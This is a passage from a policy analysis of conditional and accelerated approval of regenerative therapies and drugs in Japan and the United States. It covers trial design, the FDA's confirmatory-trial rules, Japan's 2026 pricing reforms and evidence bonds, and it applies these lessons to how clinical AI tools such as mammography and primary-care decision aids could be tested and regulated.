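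If the investigators compare mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe, the false benefit disappears, but only if the records of severity are accurate. If the records put a quarter of patients in the wrong category, the comparison still shows a false benefit of about 9 points. The investigators cannot adjust for differences that nobody writes down, such as a patient's determination or a surgeon's private doubts.

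Waiting time can bias the comparison as well. A patient who dies while technicians are still growing the cells never joins the treated group. If investigators measure the controls' survival from diagnosis, the control group includes such deaths, and the treatment appears to prolong life. They have to measure survival in both groups from the same stage of the illness.

### Japan's six design points

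In March 2024 the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) published a second guidance document, *Projects for preparing evaluation guidance for next-generation medical devices* (2024), alongside the one on predicting efficacy. It deals with products made from mesenchymal stem cells, but MHLW suggests that makers of other regenerative products consult it too. It covers six features of the follow-up study: sample size, number of sites, objective endpoints, randomisation, blinding and the control group. If a study is inadequate on these points, its data cannot support full approval.

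The treated and control groups both need enough patients to make a chance result unlikely. The maker and the regulators agree on a minimum for each product, taking into account how many patients Japan has, how ill they are and whether they have alternatives. A maker that wants to adjust the sample size after an interim look at the results must define the procedure in advance. Otherwise it could keep recruiting until a good result appeared by chance.

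Running the study at several sites shows whether the results depend on one unusually skilled team. Some cells deteriorate during transport, which may restrict the study to hospitals near the factory. The maker then has to justify using so few sites.

Objective endpoints such as death limit the influence of hope, which may affect how a doctor scores symptoms. But there may be too few deaths to compare, so the maker has to estimate the number of events before choosing the endpoint. It also has to set the criterion for success before the study starts and allow for natural recovery.

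When someone has to assess the patient, blinding the assessor deals with the same problem. Even if the patient knows which treatment they received, a doctor who has not seen their history can score a scan or a walking test. The ministry prefers several assessors or an outside party, with an independent central committee to review their judgements. A maker that leaves the assessment to the treating doctor must explain why. Blinding the assessor does not remove a placebo effect, though, because a hopeful patient may really walk further.

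Randomisation protects against unrecorded differences between groups, such as motivation, family support or the surgeon's doubts. MHLW accepts that it may be impractical after approval, since few patients whose existing treatment has failed will agree to go without the new product. A maker that does not randomise must give its reasons.

Without randomisation, the choice of controls largely determines how much bias remains. MHLW discusses several sources of controls, and each has its own weakness.

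| Source of controls | Why they may differ from treated patients | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospitals, same period | Those who go without may be the ones unfit for the product | Matching on medical background |
| Other hospitals, same period | Different patients, skills and rehabilitation | Standard assessments at every site |
| Earlier patients | Drugs and rehabilitation have improved since, and records may have gaps | Checking the records before the study begins |
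| Patient registry | Hospitals may enrol patients in a different way | A validated registry, with statistical adjustment |

MHLW prefers prospective controls from the hospitals that use the product or from equivalent ones. Investigators should keep enrolling controls for as long as they enrol treated patients. Surgeons improve with practice and learn which patients to choose, so the last patients to receive a therapy may do better than the first. If control enrolment stops early, general improvements in care that the controls never received look like effects of the product.

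Matching works with only a few factors. When there are more, the ministry recommends a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics would receive the treatment. Investigators then compare treated and untreated patients with similar scores. This method can account only for recorded characteristics, so it would fail in the same way as the matching in the example above.

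MHLW concedes that the results of a post-marketing survey may remain questionable even after investigators have removed as much bias as they can. It also warns that weak entry evidence makes efficacy harder to verify later. These are reasons not to combine a loose entry test with an external control, as Japan has mostly done. The more practical remedy is to start assigning patients at random before approval, while the product is still hard to get.

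### Starting the trial before approval

The US FDA has more experience with early approval than any other regulator. To receive accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious disease and improve a surrogate endpoint, or another early measure, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half had become full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. In 2022, government inspectors found that 104 drugs still had unfinished confirmatory trials and 35 had missed their original completion dates.

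These trials matter because early signals can mislead. In 2008 the FDA gave Genentech's drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials showed no benefit for tumour growth or survival. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, the studies behind accelerated approvals are often small, often uncontrolled and rarely blinded. They therefore have much in common with Japan's entry trials.

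In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets three conditions for counting a trial as under way: a realistic completion date, enough progress and planning to make that date credible, and some patients already enrolled in the confirmatory stage.

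The FDA's main reason is that randomised trials, especially those with a placebo, are hard to run once anyone can get the drug. If the agency expects particular trouble with recruitment, it may insist that the company finish enrolling before approval. It may waive the requirement for some rare diseases, or when a trial has to wait for an outbreak. In May 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, and according to a column in Clinical Leader (2026), its broader guidance on accelerated approval was not final either.

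The same guidance allows one trial to support both decisions. Investigators assign patients at random from the start and compare the groups on an early measure at a date fixed in advance. If the result is good enough for accelerated approval, they keep following the same patients until they can compare an outcome such as survival. This design would also suit AI tools, whose developers can often count errors within weeks but may have to wait years to see what happens to the people affected.

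#### Evidence on the early start

Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that, in FDA data on cancer drugs, moving from accelerated to full approval took an average of three years if the confirmatory trial was already running and 4.9 years if it began later. *Association between preapproval confirmatory trial initiation and conversion to traditional approval* (Shahzad, Naci and Wagner, 2023) extended the analysis to drugs for other diseases. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also found that an early start was associated with quicker decisions.

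Tibau and colleagues then updated the findings for cancer drugs that received accelerated approval up to 2022, following them until August 2024. The table combines their results with those of *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by much of the same team. Each approval in the table is for one drug in one use.

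| | Trial running at approval | Trial not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals with a final outcome | 100 | 33 |
| Became full approvals | 81 | 21 |
| Median time to full approval | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Withdrawn | 19 | 12 |
| Median time to withdrawal | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

When follow-up trials started early, regulators were quicker both to confirm approvals and to withdraw them. Patients were exposed for about half as long to drugs that turned out not to deserve approval. Part of the difference is simply the head start a trial gets by beginning before approval, but patients still benefit because they spend less time using an unproven drug.

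These comparisons have the same weakness as an external control, because nobody assigned companies at random to start early. Companies may hurry with the drugs they believe in most. In the Tibau data, drugs with little benefit in their first trials took a median of 3.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 2.4 years for the rest. The share of approvals that ended in withdrawal was also lower with an early start, 19 per cent against 36 per cent, but the link was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing many factors at once. There is fairly strong evidence that an early start speeds up the answer, but only weak evidence that it goes with better drugs.

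It is harder to say whether the 2022 reform has helped. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, but most of the later period came before the reform. The comparison also makes recent approvals look faster, because a drug approved in 2022 can appear in the later average only if it reached full approval within about two years. The paper's interviews give more direct support for the rule. Manufacturers, who bear its cost, largely agreed that it helps recruitment, because fewer patients join a trial once they can get the drug outside it.

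#### Where the rule is hard to apply

Small companies may not have the money to start a confirmatory trial before approval. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that damages the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. It had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in September 2025, and the company had to begin enrolment in early 2026. A company in that position could run a small trial, but only after approval brought in the money.

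Some researchers question whether the proof must come from randomised trials. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes in ordinary care and found that patients did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than on existing treatments. It suggests that regulators may need to look beyond randomised evidence for relatively rare conditions. Three of the four authors work for Genentech. The suggestion is reasonable for a disease with 150 patients, but patients in ordinary care still choose their drugs, so the comparison can mislead in the way the table of mild and severe cases shows. Avastin's randomised trials also went against Genentech's own early evidence.

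The FDA already requires less evidence where trials are difficult. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* covers eight gene therapies with accelerated approval. For cancer products approved because tumours shrank, the FDA then required evidence that included longer follow-up and additional groups of patients. This evidence shows how long an effect lasts, but on its own it doesn't provide a comparison group.

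Japan requires makers to have an agreed study plan at conditional approval, but not to have started the study. Once the product is on sale, Japan's practice of following everyone who receives it leaves nobody to randomise. Hakariya and colleagues propose starting confirmatory trials before conditional approval. This would give answers sooner, and makers could still recruit a randomised control group.

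### How many cases an AI study needs

To compare two rates, such as recovery with and without a product, investigators need roughly this many people in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. z₁ is 1.645 at MHLW's relaxed 10 per cent significance level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80 per cent power. If 30 per cent of patients recover without a therapy and the maker hopes for 50 per cent with it, then n = 6.18 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 72 patients in each group.

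An AI tool usually has to show a smaller improvement on a process that already works fairly well. Suppose that clinicians make an error in 10 per cent of visits and that a diagnostic aid cuts this to 8 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent level, z₁ is 1.96, and n = 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 in each group. That is about 45 times as many people as the cell therapy needs, but a chain of clinics with 500 patients a day would see the 6,400 needed for both groups in about two weeks.

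Assigning clinicians instead of patients increases the sample a study needs, because visits to the same clinician resemble each other and each adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of visits per clinician and ρ measures how alike those visits are. With 100 visits per clinician and a ρ of 0.02, each group needs about 9,600 visits, from about 96 clinicians. Rare harms also require a larger sample. To detect a fall in serious harm from one visit in 1,000 to one in 2,000, each group needs about 47,000 visits.

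It can also be hard to keep a control group from using AI. People assigned to go without a mental health chatbot can open another one on their phones. If 40 per cent of them do, and it helps them just as much, the difference between the groups shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size and the study needs 2.8 times as many people to detect it. Makers of accelerated-approval drugs have a similar problem once patients can get the drug outside the trial. If an AI tool works only inside a clinic's record system, its developer can avoid the problem by leaving the tool switched off for some clinicians.

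Slow outcomes are a better excuse than small numbers of users for deploying a system before the evidence is complete. A chatbot's developer can measure symptoms after three months but has to wait at least a year to learn whether users relapse, however many users it has. It can still randomly assign users to the chatbot or a comparison group from the first day, so that it can compare relapse rates once the data are available.

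### Randomised trials of AI in everyday use

The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's ordinary breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, investigators randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read those with low or moderate scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

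Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial*, report that radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the control group. The radiologists using AI did 44 per cent fewer readings, and their false alarm rate was almost the same, at 1.5 per cent compared with 1.4 per cent in the control group.

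Finding more cancers does not prove that women are better off, since some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The investigators had therefore chosen a primary endpoint that takes longer to measure: interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include tumours that the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 82 interval cancers among the women screened with AI (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among the controls (1.76 per 1,000).

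The investigators set out to show that AI was not worse by more than 20 per cent. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate among controls, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software met that standard. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. By the formula above, the investigators would need more than half a million women in each group to confirm a difference of the size they observed. The result is still useful to a health service that is short of radiologists, because it shows that AI can remove nearly half the reading work without a large loss of safety.

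MASAI also shows that a large trial can still take years to produce its primary result. With 53,000 women in each group, it could report on cancer detection early, but the primary result came almost five years after the first woman joined. A regulator that had approved the software provisionally for two years would have had to decide on detection alone or extend the period.

A study in Kenya was faster and measured something closer to daily work. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of more than 5,000 visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with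 AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

The physicians worked from the written record, which is a weakness because a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI also helped evaluate a product built on its own model. An independent study with patient outcomes as the primary endpoint would be more convincing, but Penda and OpenAI showed that a clinic chain can randomise clinicians without stopping its work.

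A regulator could make randomized comparisons routine by using the limits it already sets on early use. If twenty clinics apply for ten places in the first year, it can draw lots and ask the ten that must wait to record the same outcomes as the ten selected. The lottery doesn't make any more clinics wait, since there are only ten places. With only twenty clinics, however, the two groups may differ considerably by chance. Switching the tool on for a random half of the clinicians or patients within each clinic will usually give a more precise answer.

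### When the model changes during the study

The cells in a therapy vary, but the maker does not normally replace the product halfway through a study, whereas AI developers often do. AI Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI released that model's successor, GPT-5, the month after publishing the Penda results. A hospital that reads the study today is unlikely to be offered the system that Penda tested.

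One way to handle model updates during a study is to freeze the model until the study ends. That gives a clear result for a single version, but MASAI lasted long enough for a frozen model to become outdated, and the developer would have to withhold improvements from patients. Another way is to study the service with whatever version is running. Investigators compare patients with and without the tool throughout the study and record which version was used for each patient. The result is an average over several versions, so it may not show how well the last one works. This design works only if controls keep joining until the end, as is also true when surgeons improve during a study.

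#### Predetermined change control plans

US law offers a middle course for medical devices. The December 2022 legislation that reformed accelerated approval also let the FDA approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which describes how the maker will alter the device later. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new application. The FDA explained what it expects for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024).

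A plan has three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what score the new version must reach, and how it will release the update and inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules on whether a new submission is needed.

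A plan that describes software changes in advance suits a program that reads one kind of scan. It suits a tool built on a general-purpose model less well, because the model's developer may replace the model entirely, and the tool's maker can hardly describe that change beforehand. The tests in such a plan also normally measure performance, such as the share of fractures the software finds, and don't show whether clinicians will respond to the new version as they did to the old one.

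#### When old evidence can carry over

A developer can check an update with fewer cases by running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases. Suppose the old version makes errors in 8 per cent of cases and the developer wants to show that the new one is not worse by more than one percentage point. With separate groups of cases, the developer would need about 11,600 for each version. If both versions answer the same cases, and exactly one version is right in 4 per cent of them, about 3,100 cases are enough in all. A developer with a stock of scored cases could run this test in a day.

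When updates follow each other quickly, the developer should compare each new version with the one that the randomised study tested, rather than with the previous version. The diagnostic aid in the example cut errors from 10 to 8 per cent. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the version before it, two updates can erase that benefit while passing every test. The developer should also set the margin by which a new version may be worse well below the benefit that the study found.

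Such a test only helps if the score tracks what happens to patients. MHLW wants makers of cell therapies to use their follow-up data to learn which measurable qualities of a batch go with better results. An AI developer could likewise check whether the cases on which its model scored well were also the ones in which patients benefited. Kaltenboeck and colleagues warn that a surrogate endpoint must predict how the outcome changes after treatment, not merely correlate with the outcome, and the same applies to a model's score.

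A reasonable rule would let evidence carry over to a new version when the task, the users and the kind of patients stay the same, the new version passes a test on the clinic's own recent cases, and clinicians see its advice in the same form. If the old version only flagged abnormal scans and the new one starts to suggest treatments, it changes what clinicians do, so it needs a new randomised comparison, with the old study serving as entry evidence. A developer that has kept the old version working can often run that comparison cheaply by giving half of the clinicians the new version while the rest keep the old one.

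## Getting the promised evidence delivered

A company that already sells its product at full price has little reason to finish the study it promised. A good result only lets it keep selling, a bad one ends the sales, and the study costs money either way. Patients also have little reason to join a randomised trial if public insurance covers the therapy, because they might be assigned to go without it. Matsui and colleagues make both points about Japan's conditionally approved products.

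The strength of this argument depends on what happens to a maker that delivers nothing. Suppose future sales would bring the maker 1,000 million yen in profit, the study costs 300 million, and a failed study ends the sales. The table shows how much the maker gains or loses, on average, by delivering the study rather than nothing.

| If the maker delivers no study | Maker sees a 50% chance of success | Maker sees a 20% chance of success |
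|---|---|---|
| Sales continue at full price | −800 million yen | −1,100 million yen |
| Sales continue at 46% of the normal profit | −260 million yen | −560 million yen |
| Sales end | +200 million yen | −100 million yen |
| Sales end and the maker loses a deposit of 150 million yen | +350 million yen | +50 million yen |

The expiry date makes the largest difference. A lower price helps, but in this example a maker that can sell indefinitely without proof still does better by not looking for it. Even with an expiry date, a maker that privately doubts its product may skip the study, sell until the deadline and leave the market, so nobody learns whether the product helped the people who used it.

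Japan's record fits the third row better than the first. All three makers whose deadlines have passed filed a study while insurers were paying the full price, although Terumo needed three more years for HeartSheet. Matsui and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about whether companies would deliver any evidence. Their prediction was more accurate about its quality, since none of the three companies ran a randomised follow-up study and the law gave them no reason to do more than regulators required.

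### Who paid for the first products

Japan's public insurance pays for medicines at prices that the government sets on the advice of the Central Social Insurance Medical Council (Chuikyo), which includes insurers, doctors and public-interest members. In November 2014 the council decided to treat conditionally approved products like other regenerative products, pricing each as a drug or as a device. Officials found no comparable product for the first four, so they based each price on the maker's costs plus a normal profit.

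HeartSheet cost 14.76 million yen per treatment, according to Hakariya and colleagues. That matches the combined official price of one kit for collecting muscle and five for growing sheets. Stemirac went on sale in February 2019 at 14,957,755 yen a dose, including a 10 per cent premium for pioneering products. Delytact received that premium and another 10 per cent for its small market, according to MHLW's pricing papers. So Japan paid the usual profit on unproven therapies and in two cases added a premium.

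Officials had forecast 123 HeartSheet patients in the fifth year alone, but Terumo enrolled 67 in eight years. At the list price, those 67 treatments would have cost about 990 million yen, or 20 million yen for each of the 49 patients in the efficacy analysis.

Matsui and colleagues argue that patients in effect subsidised the company's development costs by paying part of the bill. In an ordinary trial, the company usually supplies the product free. The pricing formula partly supports their argument. For products priced as devices, as HeartSheet was, officials now count the cost of post-marketing studies among the expenses the price must cover. If they did the same in 2015, buyers paid for the follow-up as well as the sheets.

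Patients bore only a small part of this because Japan caps what they pay. Most of the money came from insurance contributions. Taxpayers had already contributed through the government's 2013 decision to spend about 110 billion yen over ten years on stem cell and regenerative research, according to 塚崎 (2026), in *〈iPS細胞製品が保険適用〉日本が再生医療を｢産業化｣するために不可欠なこと*. The strongest complaint is that the public took most of the financial risk while the company kept an ordinary profit margin.

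### The payment rules of January 2026

When officials told the council on 3 July and 7 August 2024 that they were removing the two failed products, Collategene and HeartSheet, from the price lists, members asked for a review of how insurance covers conditional products. In March 2025 a senior ministry official said that post-marketing evaluation also needed a review, according to Pharma Japan's *It's Time to Review Conditional Approval System for Regenerative Medicines* (2025).

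The question became urgent with Elevidys, which MHLW approved in May 2025 although its phase III trial had missed the primary endpoint. The ministry cited better results on secondary measures, such as how long a boy takes to get up from the floor. The next day, council members representing insurers and doctors asked for an explanation of the predicted efficacy and the prospects for full approval, and asked whether the reviewers had learned from HeartSheet and Collategene. In June the government paused the coverage talks over safety concerns.

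On 12 November 2025 the council's joint pricing panel backed a plan to halve the profit allowed on conditional products. One member had compared conditional approval to a provisional driving licence. Others accepted that a price too low to keep the product on sale would defeat the purpose of conditional approval, but asked how much profit the public should guarantee while efficacy was uncertain. The full council adopted the rules on 14 January 2026, and officials applied them first to Elevidys (Pharma Japan, *Japan Sets New Pricing Rules for Conditionally Approved Regenerative Medicines*, 2026).

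#### Half the profit

The halved margin applies when officials build the price up from costs. The average margin for drugs is 15.8 per cent of the manufacturer's price, so a conditional product now gets 7.9 per cent. If a treatment costs 8.42 million yen to make, sell and study, the manufacturer's price is 10 million yen under the old rule and 9.14 million under the new one. The change lowers the price by about 9 per cent and cuts the profit by more than half, from 1.58 million yen to 0.72 million.

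Once a product has full approval, the council can restore the margin. In this example, the maker would then earn 0.86 million yen more on every later sale, which gives it a reason to finish early. Delay also becomes less profitable, because a company selling through a three-year extension earns less than half as much per patient as before.

The rule has three weaknesses. Products priced as devices had an average margin of only 8 per cent in 2025, so halving it cuts their price by about 4 per cent. For an imported product, officials start from the import cost, which may already include the foreign supplier's profit. The halved margin also does not apply if officials can price the product by comparison with a similar one.

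#### Premiums after proof

The council also stopped considering premiums for usefulness at a product's first pricing. These premiums range from 5 to 120 per cent for drugs, although officials adjust the rates for regenerative products by market size. A company can now earn one only at full approval, for example by showing objectively that its product works better or more safely than existing treatment.

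This could be a bigger reward than the restored margin. A 35 per cent premium on the 10 million yen product would bring in 3.5 million yen per patient, four times as much. It should also encourage better studies, because superiority is hard to prove with weak external controls. But the council removed a usefulness premium at entry that none of the earlier conditional products had received, and kept one at full approval that companies had been able to seek since 2020.

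#### Rules that favour waiting

Other premiums, such as those for rare diseases, remain available from the start. Some council members wanted conditional products to wait until full approval for a scheme that protects innovative drugs from price cuts, but the council kept the scheme open to those that qualify.

The council postponed cost-effectiveness assessment until full approval because the data at entry are too thin for it. In this assessment, officials compare a product's extra cost with its extra benefit and may cut its price. The postponement makes sense scientifically, but it means that proving efficacy may expose a maker to a price cut sooner. The effect is limited because the assessment mainly covers products with large sales or very high prices and usually exempts those for designated rare diseases.

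### Would lower prices deter research?

The Forum for Innovative Regenerative Medicine (FIRM), the industry body, warned in February 2026 that the new pricing could discourage research and development, according to Pharma Japan's *FIRM Warns Conditional Approval Pricing Change Could Chill Regenerative Medicine R&D* (2026). At a hearing in October 2025, FIRM had asked officials to judge costs and profit product by product and to keep the premiums that are not based on usefulness. The council rejected the request on profit margins but agreed to keep the premiums.

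The sums a company gives up look too small to decide whether it develops a therapy. Amchepry's price is 55.3 million yen (塚崎, 2026, *住友ファーマが発売した世界初iPS細胞由来のパーキンソン治療薬は薬価5530万円､これから問われる｢価値｣の証明*). If officials calculated that price from costs and allowed half the normal margin, Sumitomo Pharma gives up at most about 4.4 million yen per patient, or some 150 million yen over the 35 patients it plans to treat. Its main reward would come in the years after full approval, if the cells work.

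Companies have also kept selling. Elevidys entered the price list on 19 February 2026 at 304,972,042 yen per patient. In May the council cleared Amchepry, Akuugo and a third product, which Pharma Japan's *Chuikyo Clears NHI Listing for Amchepry, Akuugo, and Zolgensma Intrathecal* (2026) described as "all carrying hefty price tags". This is only weak evidence against FIRM, because these companies had spent their development money before the rules changed. If investors have become more cautious, the number of new trials should fall over the next few years.

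FIRM's better argument is about small companies. In November 2025 it told the government that investment in Japanese start-ups was a few percent of the level abroad, especially at the later stages, and listed poor returns under the pricing system as a weakness. A start-up that relies on early sales to pay for its follow-up study could run out of money when the margin halves. FIRM also counted 16 approvals in the 2020s as a strength, but they came under the old prices, and many were ordinary approvals, which the new margin does not affect.

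Some deterrence would be welcome. The companies most affected are those that count on profits from the conditional period because they don't expect to pass the final test. A company confident of its product loses some income for a few years and can then recover its margin.

Critics outside the industry want to go much further. *iPS細胞製品アムシェプリ及びリハートに関する承認を取り消し、保険適用をしないこと等を求める意見書* (2026), published in April by the Japanese drug-safety watchdog 薬害オンブズパースン会議, called on the minister to revoke the approvals of Amchepry and ReHeart, and on the council to refuse insurance coverage. Without it, few patients could pay 55 million yen, and the follow-up studies would stall unless the companies gave the therapies away. Giving them away would amount to running an ordinary clinical trial, which many critics think the products needed in the first place.

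### Comparing the levers

Price is one of several tools a regulator or buyer can use to get a study finished. Some make the study possible, some make delays visible, and others penalize delay.

| Lever | Where authorities have tried it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Registering every user | Japan, for conditional products | Three of three makers filed a study, one after an extension |
| Progress reports | Japan, yearly; United States, about every 180 days since the 2022 reform | Delay is easier to see; effect on completion unclear |
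| Lower provisional price | Japan since January 2026; Germany from month 13 | No Japanese verdict yet; insolvent German makers cannot repay |
| Evidence bond | None of the schemes in this comparison | Unknown |
| Limit on users | Utah's reviewed first renewals; restricted AI models | Used to contain harm, not to speed up a study |
| Fines | Written into the EU's AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems not yet in force |

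Registration cannot create a control group, and it did not stop Terumo from leaving 18 treated HeartSheet patients out of its efficacy analysis. A register works best as the base for a randomised trial.

Progress reports are most useful when they are public. A public table comparing the number of patients enrolled with the number promised would have shown how far behind HeartSheet was long before its deadline, and hospitals could have decided whether to keep offering it. Japanese companies report to the ministry each year, but the ministry's strongest publication rule covers the final review. FIRM suggested at the hearing that companies receiving conditional approval sign a pledge at that time to publish their results. It also promised to help members collect data. This help matters because busy surgeons have to fill in the forms.

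An evidence bond is a deposit that the maker loses if it does not deliver an adequate study by the deadline. If it delivers one, it gets the money back whatever the result, so the bond gives it no reason to bias the data towards success. In the example at the start of the section, a maker that is certain its product will fail saves 300 million yen by skipping the study. A deposit of more than 300 million yen would make even that maker better off finishing it. The bond therefore gives makers a reason to finish the study when the threat of expiry does not, and regulators can work out how large it must be from the study's budget.

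A small company that cannot afford the study cannot afford the deposit either, but an insurer could build up the deposit by withholding part of each payment. Withholding 10 per cent of Amchepry's price for 35 patients would yield about 190 million yen. The agreement should also define an adequate study in advance, including the number of participants, the share of them followed to the end and the type of control group, so that the maker cannot reclaim its money with an uninformative study.

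Public funding could also help produce the promised evidence. Pink Sheet's *Cell, Gene Therapy Cost Recovery Options Could Include Pre-Approval Public Bridge Funding* describes an American idea for the government to fund products under conditional approval until they receive full approval. Lee Fleisher, a former chief medical officer of the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, presented it as a bridge that would not change the role of insurers. Crystal Mackall, a cell therapy researcher at Stanford, wondered whether there was appetite or money for it. Such funding would help a company that wants to finish its study but lacks the money. If a company would rather not know the results, the government would have to pay in instalments, each tied to study enrolment.

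A limit on users makes the maker's growth depend on the study. The regulator might allow 1,000 users at first, 10,000 once the control group is complete, and everyone after a good result. Such a limit hardly matters for a therapy that surgeons can give to only 35 people. Fines are easy to write into law but come late, after an investigation and often an appeal, and a bankrupt company will not pay them.

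### AI products without a set price

Most of Japan's ways of getting developers to deliver the promised evidence rely on an insurer that sets the price and pays nearly all of it. A hospital buying an AI diagnostic aid can copy part of this in its contract, by paying 70 per cent of the fee now and the rest when the developer delivers the agreed study, or by renewing only if the developer has delivered it. One hospital has little power over a large developer, but a national health service or a group of hospitals buying together has more.

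A rule that halves the price has no effect on a chatbot that is free to use. The developer still gains something from early release, usually subscribers, advertising income or a lead over its rivals, and a limit on the number of users restricts all of these. Without a limit, a service can gain millions of users before the study has enrolled anyone. If the chatbot works, people above the limit miss out on its benefits. But if the regulator fills the places by lottery, as in the earlier example of the twenty clinics, those who wait can serve as the control group.

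A bond can also work without a price. The randomised trial of a chatbot for mild depression described earlier needed about 3,200 people. At 100 dollars per participant it would cost 320,000 dollars, so a service with 100,000 users could cover it with a deposit of 3.20 dollars per user. That is a small sum for a company with paying subscribers but an obstacle for a volunteer project. The bond also has to come with an end date for the service, because a company that can keep operating after the deadline would rather lose 320,000 dollars than risk a result that closes the business.

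All these measures are harder to enforce across borders. A Japanese regulator can keep ReHeart out of Japanese hospitals, but people can open a foreign chatbot in a browser. Authorities have more control when a service needs something local, such as a contract with a public hospital, an app store listing or payment through a domestic bank. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not know who uses it. The duty to deliver the evidence then has to fall on whoever offers the model to patients or customers, since that organisation can count its users and run the comparison.

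Registration is easier for AI in one way, because most services already log each session. These logs record chatbot use but not whether the person recovered, and linking them to health records would need consent. Developers also replace models quickly. A promise to study one version within two years has little effect if the company retires that version after one, so the agreement should apply to the service and remain in force when the model is replaced.

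### A postponed deadline and a promise without one

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of regulated medical devices. These duties were due to apply to the main group of systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products a year later. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

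The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. But companies that had prepared on time gained nothing over rivals that had waited, and both now have reason to expect another postponement. Japan's extension for HeartSheet had a similar effect on one product, within a legal maximum of three years. The EU moved the date for a whole class of systems, and lawmakers can move it again. They could have made the delay less attractive by asking for something in return, such as public registration of each system and a progress report every six months, neither of which depends on finished standards.

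Even on the original dates, the Act would not have produced evidence of benefit, because its duties concern matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic aid helps its patients would still have to require that evidence in its own contract.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

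Without a deadline, a company cannot be late with a test, and if it also decides when testing is appropriate, it can hardly break its promise. The Call may still help if it gets companies used to outside testing. Each time it releases a model, any signatory could make its own promise checkable, without waiting for the others, by naming the tester and the date the results will be published.

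## Stopping, withdrawing or confirming a product in use

A regulator that lets a product into use early may later have to pause it because it harms people, end its provisional status, or withdraw it from places that have come to rely on it. Japan has done this with products that few patients received, and it twice held back a product it had already approved. AI services can reach far more people before anyone spots a problem, but a developer can switch off a hosted service within a day, whereas a surgeon cannot remove transplanted cells.

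### Elevidys: a pause before the first sale

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that almost only affects boys. Their muscles waste away because the body cannot make dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Patients usually stop walking between the ages of 10 and 14, according to PMDA. Elevidys uses a virus shell that cannot multiply to carry a gene for a shortened dystrophin into muscle cells. Doctors give it once, by drip, and cannot reverse it.

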